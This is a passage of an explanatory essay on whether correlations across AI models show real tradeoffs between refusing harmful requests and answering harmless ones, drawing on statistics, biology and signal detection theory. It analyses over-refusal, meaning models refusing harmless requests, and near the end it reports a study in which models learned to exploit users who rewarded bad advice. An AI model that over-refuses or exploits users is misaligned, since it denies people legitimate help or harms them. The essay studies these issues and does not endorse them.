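# Do correlations across AI models show real tradeoffs between safety properties?

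## The inference from a correlation across models to a tradeoff

A cross-model correlation is a correlation between two scores in which each data point is one AI model. Researchers who study the safety of large language models often score a set of models (a panel) on two desirable properties and check whether the models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. When they find this pattern, they often conclude that the two properties trade off, meaning that past some point, a developer who wants more of one has to give up some of the other. That conclusion requires several further assumptions, because the correlation only describes a group of finished models, while a tradeoff is a claim about what developers could build.

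Invented figures for six models show the kind of evidence at issue:

| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 58 |
| B | 95 | 81 |
| C | 90 | 66 |
| D | 84 | 76 |
| E | 71 | 88 |
| F | 60 | 93 |

Model A refuses nearly every harmful request, but it also refuses 42% of the harmless ones. Model F answers almost every harmless request, but it also answers 40% of the harmful ones. This table doesn't show that making a model safer makes it less helpful, though a paper containing it might well include that claim. A and F are separate products, perhaps from different companies, and nobody made one by modifying the other.

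### How models come to differ

Developers build a language model in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, describes. During pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous and varied body of data for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal about language and the world but has not been trained as an assistant. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant. This may involve training it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), or rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones (reinforcement learning), often based on people's judgements of which answers are better. A chat model learns most of its refusal habits at this stage. Results from a panel that mixed base and chat models would therefore be hard to interpret, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart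 and colleagues, 2024), a study of how far safety tests track general ability, analyses 27 base models and 26 chat models separately.

Developers reuse much of the training recipe, meaning the data, methods and settings that go into a model, within a model family such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, scored 21 models whose parameters anyone can download. They found that refusal and compliance behaviour varied less within a family than between families, even across generations and sizes. A correlation across six models may therefore rest on fewer than six independent cases.

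### What the two columns measure

Each column of the invented table would come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The rule may be a crude search for phrases like "I cannot", or another language model may judge each answer.

The first column concerns harmful compliance, a failure in which the model carries out a request it ought to refuse. The second concerns over-refusal, in which the model refuses a harmless request, often because it looks like a harmful one. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), a large test of over-refusal, counts a refusal as over-refusal when a safe and plausible answer was possible. One of its examples is a shopkeeper who asks which methods of shoplifting to look out for.

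Hasan and Biswas express both failures as probabilities. Their over-refusal rate is the probability that a model refuses a benign prompt, and their harmful compliance rate is the probability that it produces unsafe output in response to a toxic prompt. They also allow for a harmless reply that engages with a toxic prompt. The invented table omits this possibility, so its models either refuse a harmful request or carry it out. On the OR-Bench prompts, Llama-3-8B had an over-refusal rate of 11.12% and a harmful compliance rate of 0.30%, while DeepSeek-R1-7B had rates of 0.26% and 29.71%. Anyone who saw only these two models would suspect a tradeoff, and the usual way to check whether it holds across the whole panel is to compute a correlation.

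### Correlation and its sign

Two correlation coefficients appear throughout this literature. Pearson's r uses the scores themselves. For each model, it multiplies the two scores' differences from their column averages. It then adds up these products over all the models and rescales the sum to lie between −1 and +1, reaching those extremes only when the points lie exactly on a straight line. Spearman's ρ (rho) is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures how consistently one score rises or falls as the other rises, whether or not the trend is a straight line. That suits benchmark percentages, which tend to bunch up near 0 or 100.

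Spearman's coefficient is easy to work out by hand. Rank the six models from best to worst in each column, take the difference between the two ranks, and square it:

| Model | Rank on refusing harmful requests | Rank on answering harmless ones | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | −5 | 25 |
| B | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
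| F | 6 | 1 | 5 | 25 |

The squares add up to 64. With n models and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 64) / (6 × 35) = −0.83.

Pearson's r on the raw percentages also comes to −0.83, though the two coefficients need not agree.

The minus sign depends on how the two properties are labeled. If the second column listed over-refusal instead (42 for model A, 19 for model B, and so on down to 7 for model F), its ranks would reverse and the coefficient would be +0.83. If the first column were also changed to list harmful compliance (2, 5, 10, 16, 29, 40), its ranks would reverse too, and the coefficient would return to −0.83. The six models' behavior is the same in all three versions.

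Published papers score over-refusal in opposite directions. Cui and colleagues correlate refusal rates on toxic and harmless prompts and get a Spearman correlation of +0.89 across 32 models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a model credit for whichever response the benchmark rewards, which on an over-refusal test is answering. Across 134 models, it reports correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 when two tests of refusing harmful requests are each compared with the hardest portion of OR-Bench, an over-refusal test. Despite the opposite signs, in both panels the models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

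Other authors correlate two failure rates, so a tradeoff would appear as a negative correlation without any adjustment. Hasan and Biswas report r = −0.032 between over-refusal and harmful compliance, which is essentially no correlation. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives stronger evidence of a tradeoff. Among its twelve models, those more easily hijacked by instructions planted in their input were less prone to misconduct in pursuit of a goal (Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was −0.53). That result was not significant after correction for the six pairs of benchmarks compared.

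From here on, a higher score is always better. A negative correlation then hints at a tradeoff, and the +0.89 from OR-Bench becomes −0.89. Ren and colleagues follow the same rule. For example, where a benchmark reports the proportion of attacks that succeed against a model, they use the proportion that fail.

### The argument in five premises

Cui and colleagues read their correlation as a sign that "most models show over-refusal in order to improve safety". The words "in order to", like "at the cost of" beneath the invented table, carry the reader from a pattern among models to a reason for it. Spelled out, an inference of this kind runs as follows:

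1. The correlation is not a product of chance.
2. The two scores measure two separate properties.
3. No common cause, difference between model families or rule for selecting models produces the correlation.
4. Changing one property in a given model changes the other, for the worse.
5. No available method escapes this.

Therefore the two properties are in tension.

Each premise can be false even if the table's figures are correct. With only six models drawn from a larger population, this pattern could arise by chance. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that they mistook a correlation of −0.64 among seven models for a tradeoff. Across eighteen models, the correlation was +0.02.

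Testing more models would not help if both benchmarks measured the same trait. If six models were equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and differed only in how readily they refuse, those that refuse more would score higher on the first benchmark, which rewards refusing harmful requests, and lower on the second, which penalizes refusing harmless ones. Much of the negative correlation would then come from how the two benchmarks count refusals.

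Or suppose that one company made A, B and C, and another made D, E and F. The first company spends heavily on teaching its models to refuse and, for unrelated reasons, has little good data for teaching them to be helpful. The second company is in the opposite position. These differences between the companies would then account for most of the pattern. Statisticians call a common cause like this a confounder. General capability is another candidate, since it can affect many scores at once. The choice of models can also create a correlation, even if nothing inside the models links the two properties. If developers never release a model that does badly on both, the two scores will tend to be negatively correlated among the models that remain.

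Even if the correlation survives all of this, it still compares A with F, whereas the tradeoff claim concerns A alone. The question is what would happen to A's 98% if its developer retrained it until it answered 90% of harmless requests instead of 58%. Researchers can test this causal question directly by making the change and measuring both scores before and after. A well-run experiment of this kind can establish the fourth premise without any correlation across models. Correlations get used as a substitute because anyone with access to a few dozen models can compute one, while retraining even a single model takes equipment, data and permission.

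The last premise is the hardest to establish, because it covers methods that the experimenter did not try. One way of making A more helpful might well lead it to comply with harmful requests, while another that uses better examples of requests that only sound dangerous might not. The premise is also limited to the methods "available" at a given time. A tradeoff that exists under one year's methods can disappear under the next year's, and a correlation among models already on the market mostly reflects the previous year's methods.

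If a premise fails, the conclusion loses its support but may still be true. Two properties can be in tension even if a particular correlation between them was noise. The limit applies only at the Pareto frontier, the set of attainable combinations in which neither property can improve without loss in the other. Many models fall short of that frontier. In the invented table, C and D do, because B scores better than either of them in both columns.

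The sentence beneath the table can also be read more modestly, as a claim about these six models only. A customer who must pick one of them as they stand has to choose between A's caution and F's helpfulness, whatever the cause. This claim needs almost none of the five premises, which are needed when someone draws a conclusion about the next model.

Developers do draw such lessons, and believing in a tradeoff affects which drawbacks they accept and which problems they work on. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and diverted to a less capable model. Anthropic expected to frustrate legitimate users and "chose to make this tradeoff" because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It also worked to reduce the burden on those users. By August 2026 it had rewritten the filter's rules and retrained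 it, and diversions fell by about 85% in its tests, while the filter still generally caught harmful requests and professional research with possible dangerous uses. OpenAI, in *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, describes improving safety and helpfulness together as a core research challenge. For GPT-5 it replaced the older training, in which a model either complied in full or refused, with training that penalised unsafe answers and rewarded safe ones for being useful. It reports gains on both properties over the refusal-based approach. A team convinced that the tradeoff was fixed would have had little reason to look for such gains.

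## What a real tradeoff is, and why it need not appear as a negative correlation

If we plot every model a developer could build with its methods, data and budget, including those never built, with one desirable property on each axis, the points fill a region called the attainable set. The tradeoff occurs along the region's upper right-hand edge, the Pareto frontier, where improving one property means losing some of the other. From a point inside the region, a developer can improve one property without losing any of the other.

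Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give a test for whether two goals compete. If a single attainable point is at least as good as every other attainable point on both goals, the goals do not compete, and the frontier shrinks to that point. If the frontier contains several different points, there is a tradeoff. By this test many pairs of properties trade off somewhere, so it is usually more useful to ask how much of one property a developer gives up for a little more of the other. That amount is the slope of the frontier, and it can be large at one end and almost zero at the other.

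A developer who cares about both properties can give each a weight and build the model with the highest weighted total. Any model chosen this way lies on the frontier, as Boyd and Vandenberghe show, and changing the weights moves the choice along it. Two equally skilled developers with different priorities will therefore release different models.

Nobody can plot the attainable set, so researchers plot the models that exist. Hasan and Biswas mark a Pareto frontier among their 21 models, the models that no other in the panel beats on both over-refusal and harmful compliance. This helps someone choose among the 21, but it is weak evidence of a limit, because the frontier of any panel slopes downward by construction. If one frontier model is better than another on over-refusal, it must be worse on harmful compliance, or it would beat the other on both.

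Random scores would produce the same picture. Suppose the two scores are unrelated and we rank the 21 models by the first. The model in place k is unbeaten only if it has the best second score among the top k, which happens with probability 1/k. The expected number of unbeaten models is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/21, or about 3.6, and they would form a descending staircase even though there is no tradeoff.

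### Four claims that share a word

In the strictest sense, a tradeoff is a mathematical impossibility that no method can ever get around. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved one about fairness in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their paper followed a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to be arrested again. Critics found that it was more likely to overstate the risk of African-American defendants and to understate the risk of white defendants. Other analysts replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same rate of rearrest in each.

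Kleinberg and colleagues turned these complaints and replies into three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30% really are rearrested.
- Balance for the negative class: people who are not rearrested have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who are rearrested have the same average score in both groups.

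They proved that a scoring rule can meet all three only if the two groups have the same overall rate of rearrest or the data allow perfect prediction.

The core of the proof fits in a paragraph. Let r be the share of a group that is rearrested, x the average score of its members who are not, and y the average score of those who are. Calibration forces the group's scores to average r, so

(1 − r)x + ry = r.

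The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Suppose r is 0.5 in one group and 0.2 in the other. The equations are then x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1, whose only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. This is perfect prediction, since everyone who will not be rearrested gets a 0 and everyone who will gets a 1. If r is the same in both groups, the two equations are identical and have many solutions.

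The tradeoff holds however the scores are computed, so a better algorithm does not remove it. Accepting approximate versions of the three conditions does not help much either, since Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a rule can come close to meeting all three only when the data come close to one of the two exceptions. But the tradeoff arises only when base rates are unequal, prediction is imperfect, and all three conditions are required. Without the calibration requirement, a rule can satisfy both kinds of balance.

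No theorem of this kind rules out a model that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one. A model that always recognised harm would do both, just as perfect prediction is exempt from the fairness theorem. The one narrow exception is when people with harmful and harmless aims send identical requests. For example, a shopkeeper and a thief can type the same question about shoplifting. If the model knows nothing else about them and refuses that question 70% of the time, it refuses the thief 70% of the time and answers the shopkeeper 30% of the time. On such requests, these two rates always add up to 100%, however the model is trained. How much this matters depends on how many real requests are ambiguous in this way and how much context the model has.

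Most claims of tradeoffs between safety properties are about something weaker, a limit under a particular method, dataset or budget. Steering, for example, adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it runs. *OPIUM* (2026) reports that a standard refusal vector cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's harmful compliance from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also cut its full answers to harmless requests from 56% to 38%. A modified method improved on the starting model in both respects (27.5% and 61%), though it reduced harmful compliance by less than the standard vector did. The tradeoff between improving on the starting model in one respect and in the other is therefore real for someone who has only the standard vector, but not for someone who can use the modified method.

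People also use "tradeoff" to mean a developer's decision about how to balance two properties, such as Anthropic's decision to launch Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Such a decision presupposes some limit on having both, but it mainly reveals what the developer cares about, and the developer may still be some way inside the frontier. Anthropic later improved its filter, which suggests that part of what it gave up at launch was due to the filter it had at the time.

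Finally, "tradeoff" can mean just a pattern among existing models, which is all that a cross-model correlation describes. Each kind of claim takes different evidence to refute. Further models can refute a claim about a pattern. Refuting a claim about a method's limit requires a better result with that same method, and refuting a claim of impossibility requires finding a flaw in the proof or its assumptions.

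### Resources and priorities

Evolutionary biologists met this problem long before AI researchers did. An animal has limited food and energy, and what it uses for breeding it cannot use to stay alive. Yet field studies often found no correlation between breeding and survival, or a positive one, even though the tradeoff suggests a negative correlation. *Acquisition and Allocation of Resources* (van Noordwijk and de Jong, 1986, *The American Naturalist*) gave the now-standard explanation.

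In their model, each individual acquires an amount of resources A and gives a share B of it to one trait and the rest to the other, so the traits are AB and A(1 − B). The two traits always add up to A, so for a given A, any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. If an animal with 10 units raises B from 0.5 to 0.6, its traits change from 5 and 5 to 6 and 4.

What a biologist sees in the field is a population in which both A and B vary. Suppose that they vary independently, with means μ_A and μ_B and standard deviations σ_A and σ_B. The covariance of two quantities, which has the same sign as their correlation, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

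Cov = E[A²] · E[B(1 − B)] − μ_A² · μ_B(1 − μ_B)

Since E[A²] = μ_A² + σ_A² and E[B(1 − B)] = μ_B(1 − μ_B) − σ_B², multiplying out and cancelling leaves

Cov = σ_A² · μ_B(1 − μ_B) − σ_B² · (μ_A² + σ_A²).

The first term grows with the variation in resources and makes the traits rise and fall together. The second grows with the variation in shares and makes one rise as the other falls. The correlation is positive when the first term is larger and negative when the second is.

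Suppose the average individual has 10 units and splits them evenly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the share. If resources vary little (σ_A = 1), the covariance is 0.25 − 1.01 = −0.76 and the correlation is −0.60. If resources vary a lot (σ_A = 4), the covariance is 4 − 1.16 = +2.84 and the correlation is +0.55. Each individual faces the same tradeoff in both populations. The sign flips when σ_A is about 2.04, where the standard deviations of resources and of the share are each roughly 20% of their averages. Household spending works the same way. A family that spends more on its house has less left for its car, but the families with the biggest houses tend to have the most expensive cars because they are richer.

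Birds provide a good test because researchers can add eggs or chicks to a nest to make the parents work harder. In *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival*, Winder, Simons and colleagues (2025) pooled 58 results from such experiments with 20 from studies that only observed natural variation. Parents with larger clutches survived better in the observational studies, but enlarging the brood in the experiments made parents less likely to survive. With clutch size measured as a proportional increase, the effect on the log odds of survival was +0.39 in the observational studies and −0.27 in the experiments. Winder, Simons and colleagues attribute the difference to quality, meaning that some birds are in better condition or have better surroundings, and so can both raise more young and live longer. They add that birds in their last year may also lay fewer eggs because they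 are already failing.

Despite the paper's title, Winder and colleagues accept that raising more young reduces parents' survival, but they find the effect too small to explain why birds of one species lay different numbers of eggs. It became serious mostly when experimenters pushed parents beyond what their species normally does. On the frontier, these birds are mostly at points where another egg reduces survival only slightly. On the other two measures of clutch size, neither the observational nor the experimental effect was distinguishable from zero on its own, although the difference between them was significant on all three measures.

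*Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* cites two meta-analyses with similar results. One found little sign of such tradeoffs when comparing individuals, and the other found an overall positive genetic correlation between survival and other traits of this kind. Few biologists conclude from these results that breeding involves no tradeoffs.

The opposite error is to infer a tradeoff from a negative correlation. Oaks tend to make few acorns in years when they grow well, and biologists had often read this as growth and acorns competing for the tree's resources. Knops, Koenig and Carmen (2007), in *Negative correlation does not imply a tradeoff between growth and reproduction*, followed five Californian species for 13 years. The three species that ripen their acorns in the year of pollination showed the negative correlation, but the two that ripen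 them a year later did not. It is hard to see why a one-year delay would remove the pattern if growth and acorns were competing for the same resources.

Rainfall explains the negative correlation better than a tradeoff does. A wet year increases growth, but rain in the year of pollination reduces the acorn crop. In the three fast-ripening species, the good growth and the poor crop fall in the same year. In the other two, the poor crop comes a year later, when growth depends on that year's rain. The study concluded that growth and reproduction in these trees are largely independent. *Sex Allocation in California Oaks* (Knops and Koenig, 2012) later rejected a second supposed tradeoff, between male and female reproduction, even though the two were also negatively correlated. Trees on better sites produced more in total, and the share they gave to reproduction stayed constant.

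Biologists have concluded from cases like this that establishing a tradeoff requires identifying the constraint, meaning the limited resource that both traits draw on. *The Rate-Size Trade-Off Structures Intraspecific Variation in Daphnia ambigua Life History Parameters*, a study of water fleas, makes this point.

### How far the analogy carries over to AI models

For AI models, A would stand for everything that makes training go well, such as computing power, good data, skilled staff and time for testing. B would stand for priorities, such as the share of post-training effort that goes into making a model refuse harmful requests rather than making it useful. A panel that ranges from a student project to a large company's flagship varies greatly in A, so many pairs of good properties will probably correlate positively across it, including pairs that compete within any one training run. A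 panel of flagships from three similarly funded companies varies much less in A, so differences in priorities are more likely to show.

The analogy is loose in several ways. An animal cannot use the same food for two purposes, but a developer can use the same training example for two. For example, training on a harmful request and a similar harmless one, each with a good response, may teach a model to refuse the first and answer the second. The two uses therefore don't divide a fixed total, as they do in AB + A(1 − B) = A. Benchmark scores also stop at 100%, so extra effort eventually stops raising them. And developers learn from one another, publish their methods and train on the outputs of rival models, so one company's work can improve another's product.

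The assumption that A and B are independent is another weakness, and biologists have criticized it in the original model. *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?*, a review of evidence from livestock and laboratory animals, calls the assumption too restrictive for the range of strategies that species use. The assumption can affect the sign of the correlation. Suppose that three developers have resources of 9, 10 and 11, and that the richer ones give a larger share to the first property: 40%, 50% and 60%. The first property then gets 3.6, 5 and 6.6, and the second gets 5.4, 5 and 4.4. The correlation is strongly negative even though resources vary, because priorities vary with them. A company that grows rich by selling to businesses might well shift its priorities in this way.

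The model also assumes the tradeoff and is used to derive what an observer would see, so it can't be used to test whether refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones draw on a common budget. A more specific model of those two properties replaces the budget with a decision.

### Refusal as a threshold

Suppose that a model assigns each request a single number, its perceived harm, and refuses whenever that number exceeds a threshold c. Perceived harm varies among harmless requests, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For harmful requests, it follows a normal distribution with the same spread but a higher mean, d′ ("d-prime"). The larger d′ is, the less the two distributions overlap and the better the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This is signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people decide whether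 a faint signal is present.

The model refuses a share Φ(d′ − c) of harmful requests and a share Φ(−c) of harmless ones, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With d′ = 2 and c = 1, it refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. Lowering c to 0.5 raises refusals of harmful requests to 93%, but it also raises over-refusal to 31%. A developer who can adjust only the threshold c faces a real tradeoff, and varying c traces out the whole frontier.

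How much safety a model gains from extra over-refusal depends on c. Starting from c = 1, one extra percentage point of over-refusal comes with one extra point of harmful requests refused. At c = 0.5 the gain is only 0.37 of a point, and at c = 1.5 it is 2.7 points. A cautious model may therefore be giving up a lot of helpfulness for very little safety, while a permissive one could become much safer with little loss of helpfulness.

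A developer may also be able to make the model better at recognising harm. With d′ = 3 and c = 1.5, the model refuses 93% of harmful requests and only 7% of harmless ones. It is as safe as the model at d′ = 2 and c = 0.5 and over-refuses less than a quarter as often.

Five combinations are enough to show what happens across a panel:

| d′ | c | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
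|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 93 | 69 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 84 | 84 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 69 | 93 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 69 | 69 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 93 | 93 |

The three models with d′ = 2 differ only in their thresholds, and their two scores move in opposite directions. The models with d′ of 1, 2 and 3 whose thresholds sit halfway between the two distributions (c = 0.5, 1 and 1.5) have scores that rise together, with a correlation of +1. Across all five models, the correlation is 0.01. Each model faces the same kind of tradeoff whichever models it is compared with, so the near-zero correlation that Hasan and Biswas found among their 21 models does not show that there is no tradeoff between refusal and helpfulness.

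The positive pattern appears in full only if the threshold moves with d′. If d′ goes from 2 to 3 but the developer leaves c at 1, refusals of harmful requests rise from 84% to 98% while over-refusal stays at 16%, so the better recognition improves only one of the two scores.

There is an exact rule for the sign. Let b be the distance of the threshold from the halfway point, so that b = c − d′/2. If each percentage is converted back into standard deviations by inverting Φ, the score for refusing harmful requests becomes d′/2 − b and the score for answering harmless ones becomes d′/2 + b. The covariance of the two is

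Var(d′)/4 − Var(b),

and this holds even if d′ and b are themselves related. On this scale the correlation is negative when thresholds vary by more than half as much as recognition does, in standard deviations. The structure is the one van Noordwijk and de Jong found, with d′ in the place of resources and b in the place of priorities.

Real models differ in both d′ and threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, estimated d′ values from 0.98 to 4.08 across 13 models and found that changing a model's system prompt mostly moved its threshold. With that spread of d′, the thresholds would need a standard deviation above 0.43 to make the correlation negative. The 4.08 estimate comes from only about 30 requests, so the 0.43 figure is rough. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, also separated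 discrimination from threshold, in their case for decisions about whether an AI agent should act. They found that larger models within a family discriminate better, but that size does not determine the threshold.

Researchers can also move the threshold, or something much like it, inside one model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) strengthened single directions in a model's activations that promote refusal. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and the gap between them closed at high strengths. Lowering c far enough would have the same effect.

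The threshold model treats every answer as either a refusal or a non-refusal, so Gupta and Tanwisuth have to count an answer that helps with the safe part of a request and declines the rest as a non-refusal. It also puts all harm on one scale, although an AI model might be good at spotting weapons questions and poor at spotting fraud. Finally, it describes refusals only on two particular sets of test items, and the same AI model will have a different d′ on a harder set.

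### The six invented models again

With these tools it is possible to go back to the invented table of six models and ask what lies behind its correlation of −0.83. Working backwards from the two percentages for each model gives:

| Model | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless answered (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 58 | 2.26 | 0.20 |
| B | 95 | 81 | 2.52 | 0.88 |
| C | 90 | 66 | 1.69 | 0.41 |
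| D | 84 | 76 | 1.70 | 0.71 |
| E | 71 | 88 | 1.73 | 1.17 |
| F | 60 | 93 | 1.73 | 1.48 |

Models C, D, E and F are almost equally good at recognising harm and differ only in how readily they refuse. Models A and B are better at recognising it. The correlation is negative because refusal thresholds vary far more than recognition in this panel (b has a standard deviation of 0.55, against 0.18 for half of d′).

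The same figures can be used to estimate what would happen if model A's developer retrained it to answer 90% of harmless requests. If the retraining only raised A's threshold and left its d′ unchanged, A's refusals of harmful requests would fall from 98% to 83.5%. A prediction based on the other models in the panel would be about 67%, the rate between E and F, where models answer about 90% of harmless requests. That prediction is too low because E and F have a lower d′ than A. If the retraining also raised A's d′ to 3.34, its refusals of harmful requests would not fall at all. We can't tell from a table of finished models whether any available training method can raise d′ that far.

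### What the correlation is evidence of

A tradeoff need not produce a negative correlation across models. The wild birds in Winder and colleagues' data show a positive correlation even though having extra young leaves the parents worse off, and the resource and threshold models both produce positive correlations even though every individual faces a tradeoff. A negative correlation can also appear without a tradeoff, as in the example of the oaks and their rainfall.

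If the two scores are sound and the pattern is not a fluke, a negative correlation shows that whatever pushes the two properties apart varies more within the panel than whatever raises them together. Among models of similar quality, the most likely explanation is that their developers had different priorities, or at least set their thresholds differently. This is useful to a customer or regulator comparing companies. The correlation also makes a tradeoff somewhat more likely, since differences in priorities would not produce it if every developer could fully achieve both properties at once. How much more likely depends on how plausible the other explanations are for that panel.

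The sign of the correlation can also change when the tradeoffs have not. If weaker developers catch up with the leaders, the variation in A or d′ shrinks, and a positive correlation among their models can turn negative. Someone comparing the models before and after might report that safety and helpfulness had begun to conflict, when the only change was that the worst models had improved.

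## How little a handful of models can show

A correlation between two benchmarks is worth explaining only if it would also appear in a different set of models. Wang and colleagues mistook a correlation of −0.64 among seven models for a tradeoff, and they published enough detail to show how such a mistake can happen.

### A tradeoff that disappeared

The comparison used two safety tests for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether the behaviour was unsafe. The score used here was specificity, the share of harmless records that the model recognises as harmless. AgentHarm gives a model harmful tasks with several steps and measures how much of each task it completes. Its scale was reversed for this comparison so that a higher score is safer. A negative correlation between the two scores suggests that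 models cautious enough to avoid harmful tasks also judge harmless behaviour to be unsafe.

Across 18 models from eight developers, the rank correlation was +0.02. With three other ways of scoring R-Judge, it was between −0.29 and −0.05. Wang and colleagues then drew random sets of seven models from the 18. A quarter of these sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, which would have looked like evidence of a relationship. When two scores are unrelated, chance produces correlations that large about as often.

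More test items would not have helped. When Wang and colleagues resampled R-Judge's 571 records, the ranking of models barely changed. Each model also adds only one point to a cross-model correlation, however precisely we measure it.

### What seven models can rule out

A confidence interval shows which true correlations are reasonably compatible with an observed one. The usual method for correlations is due to the statistician Ronald Fisher. Correlations can't go beyond −1 or +1, so estimates near either end are lopsided, with more room to err on one side. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale to remove this:

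z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On the new scale the estimate is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. For r = −0.64 and n = 7:

- z = ½ ln(0.36 / 1.64) = −0.76
- standard deviation = 1/√4 = 0.5
- 95% interval for z = −0.76 ± 1.96 × 0.5, or −1.74 to +0.22
- converted back to correlations, −0.94 to +0.22

The results from seven models were therefore compatible with an almost perfect tradeoff, no relationship, or a weak positive one. The later figure of +0.02 lies well inside the interval, so the two results don't conflict. The same calculation for +0.02 at 18 models gives a narrower interval, −0.45 to +0.48, but halving an interval's width takes about four times as many models.

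Fisher's formula is approximate for both coefficients. It works well for Pearson's r when both scores are normally distributed. It is rougher for Spearman's ρ, where its intervals tend to be slightly too narrow.

A claim about a tradeoff extends to models that nobody has built yet, so even a complete list of today's models is a small and haphazard sample. Sampling error doesn't apply if the claim concerns only the models in the panel. Wang and colleagues treat their own 18 models this way, describing their correlations as facts about a fixed list.

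### Significance and power

A p-value is the probability that two unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least as strong as the observed one. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. In a small panel, only a very strong correlation passes:

| Models | Pearson's r needed for p < 0.05 | Spearman's ρ needed | Chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
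| 5 | 0.88 | 1.00 | about 14% |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.79 | about 22% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.65 | about 33% |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.45 | about 64% |

The second and third columns cover correlations of either sign, and the last uses Pearson's r. The early result of −0.64 is weaker than the seven-model threshold for either coefficient.

For ranks, we can find the thresholds by counting orderings. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, of which one matches the other ranking exactly and one reverses it, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/120, or 0.017. With four models it is 2/24, or 0.083, so no result can be significant at the 0.05 level. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting by language models, gives the general limit as 2/n! and warns that the usual approximate p-values for Spearman's ρ are meaningless below ten models.

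The last column of the table shows statistical power, the probability that a study will detect a real effect. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires about 29 models if the true correlation is −0.5 and about 85 if it is −0.3. These figures also come from Fisher's formula and are a little optimistic for rank correlations. For 27 models and a true correlation of 0.5, the formula predicts a power of 77%, but *STAMP* (2026), a study of how well models perform on unfamiliar data, found 68% in a simulation with ranks.

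*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when checking whether two benchmarks agree, because results from smaller sets depend heavily on which models are included. The paper uses fifteen, which gives a standard error of about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. Fifteen models are enough to tell strong agreement from none, since two benchmarks of the same ability might correlate at 0.9. Tradeoffs are unlikely to be that strong, so ten or fifteen models are too few to answer most questions about them.

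Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. If the true correlation is −0.3, a panel of seven models can reach significance only if its estimate is −0.75 or stronger, at least two and a half times the true value. Journals and readers pay more attention to significant results, so well-known correlations from small panels will tend to be exaggerated.

Even a comfortably significant correlation can shrink when more models are tested. Among the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, specificity on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With nine models, a correlation of about 0.67 is enough for significance, and Fisher's confidence interval for 0.85 is 0.43 to 0.97. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16, well outside that interval. The first nine models may not have been typical of the rest. The 0.85 may also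 have drawn attention because it was the largest of several correlations.

### Testing many pairs

A study that scores models on ten properties has 45 pairs to correlate (10 × 9 / 2). If none of the properties were related, about two of the 45 pairs would still pass p < 0.05, because 45 × 0.05 = 2.25. About half of these false alarms would be negative correlations, so the study would find roughly one spurious tradeoff on average. A reader who sees only that pair can't tell that it was picked from 45.

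The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 45 pairs, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.0011, and a panel of 20 models then needs a correlation of about 0.67 instead of 0.44. The correction reduces false positives but makes real correlations harder to detect, which is already difficult with a small panel. A researcher can avoid this loss of power by choosing a single pair to test in advance.

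In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 small chat models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded bad advice, such as encouragement to start smoking. They then measured how far each model had learned to exploit those users. They did this in three settings: a therapy chatbot, a general advice chatbot and political questions. Their main table correlates nine characteristics of the models (size, a capability score and scores on seven safety benchmarks) with six outcomes.

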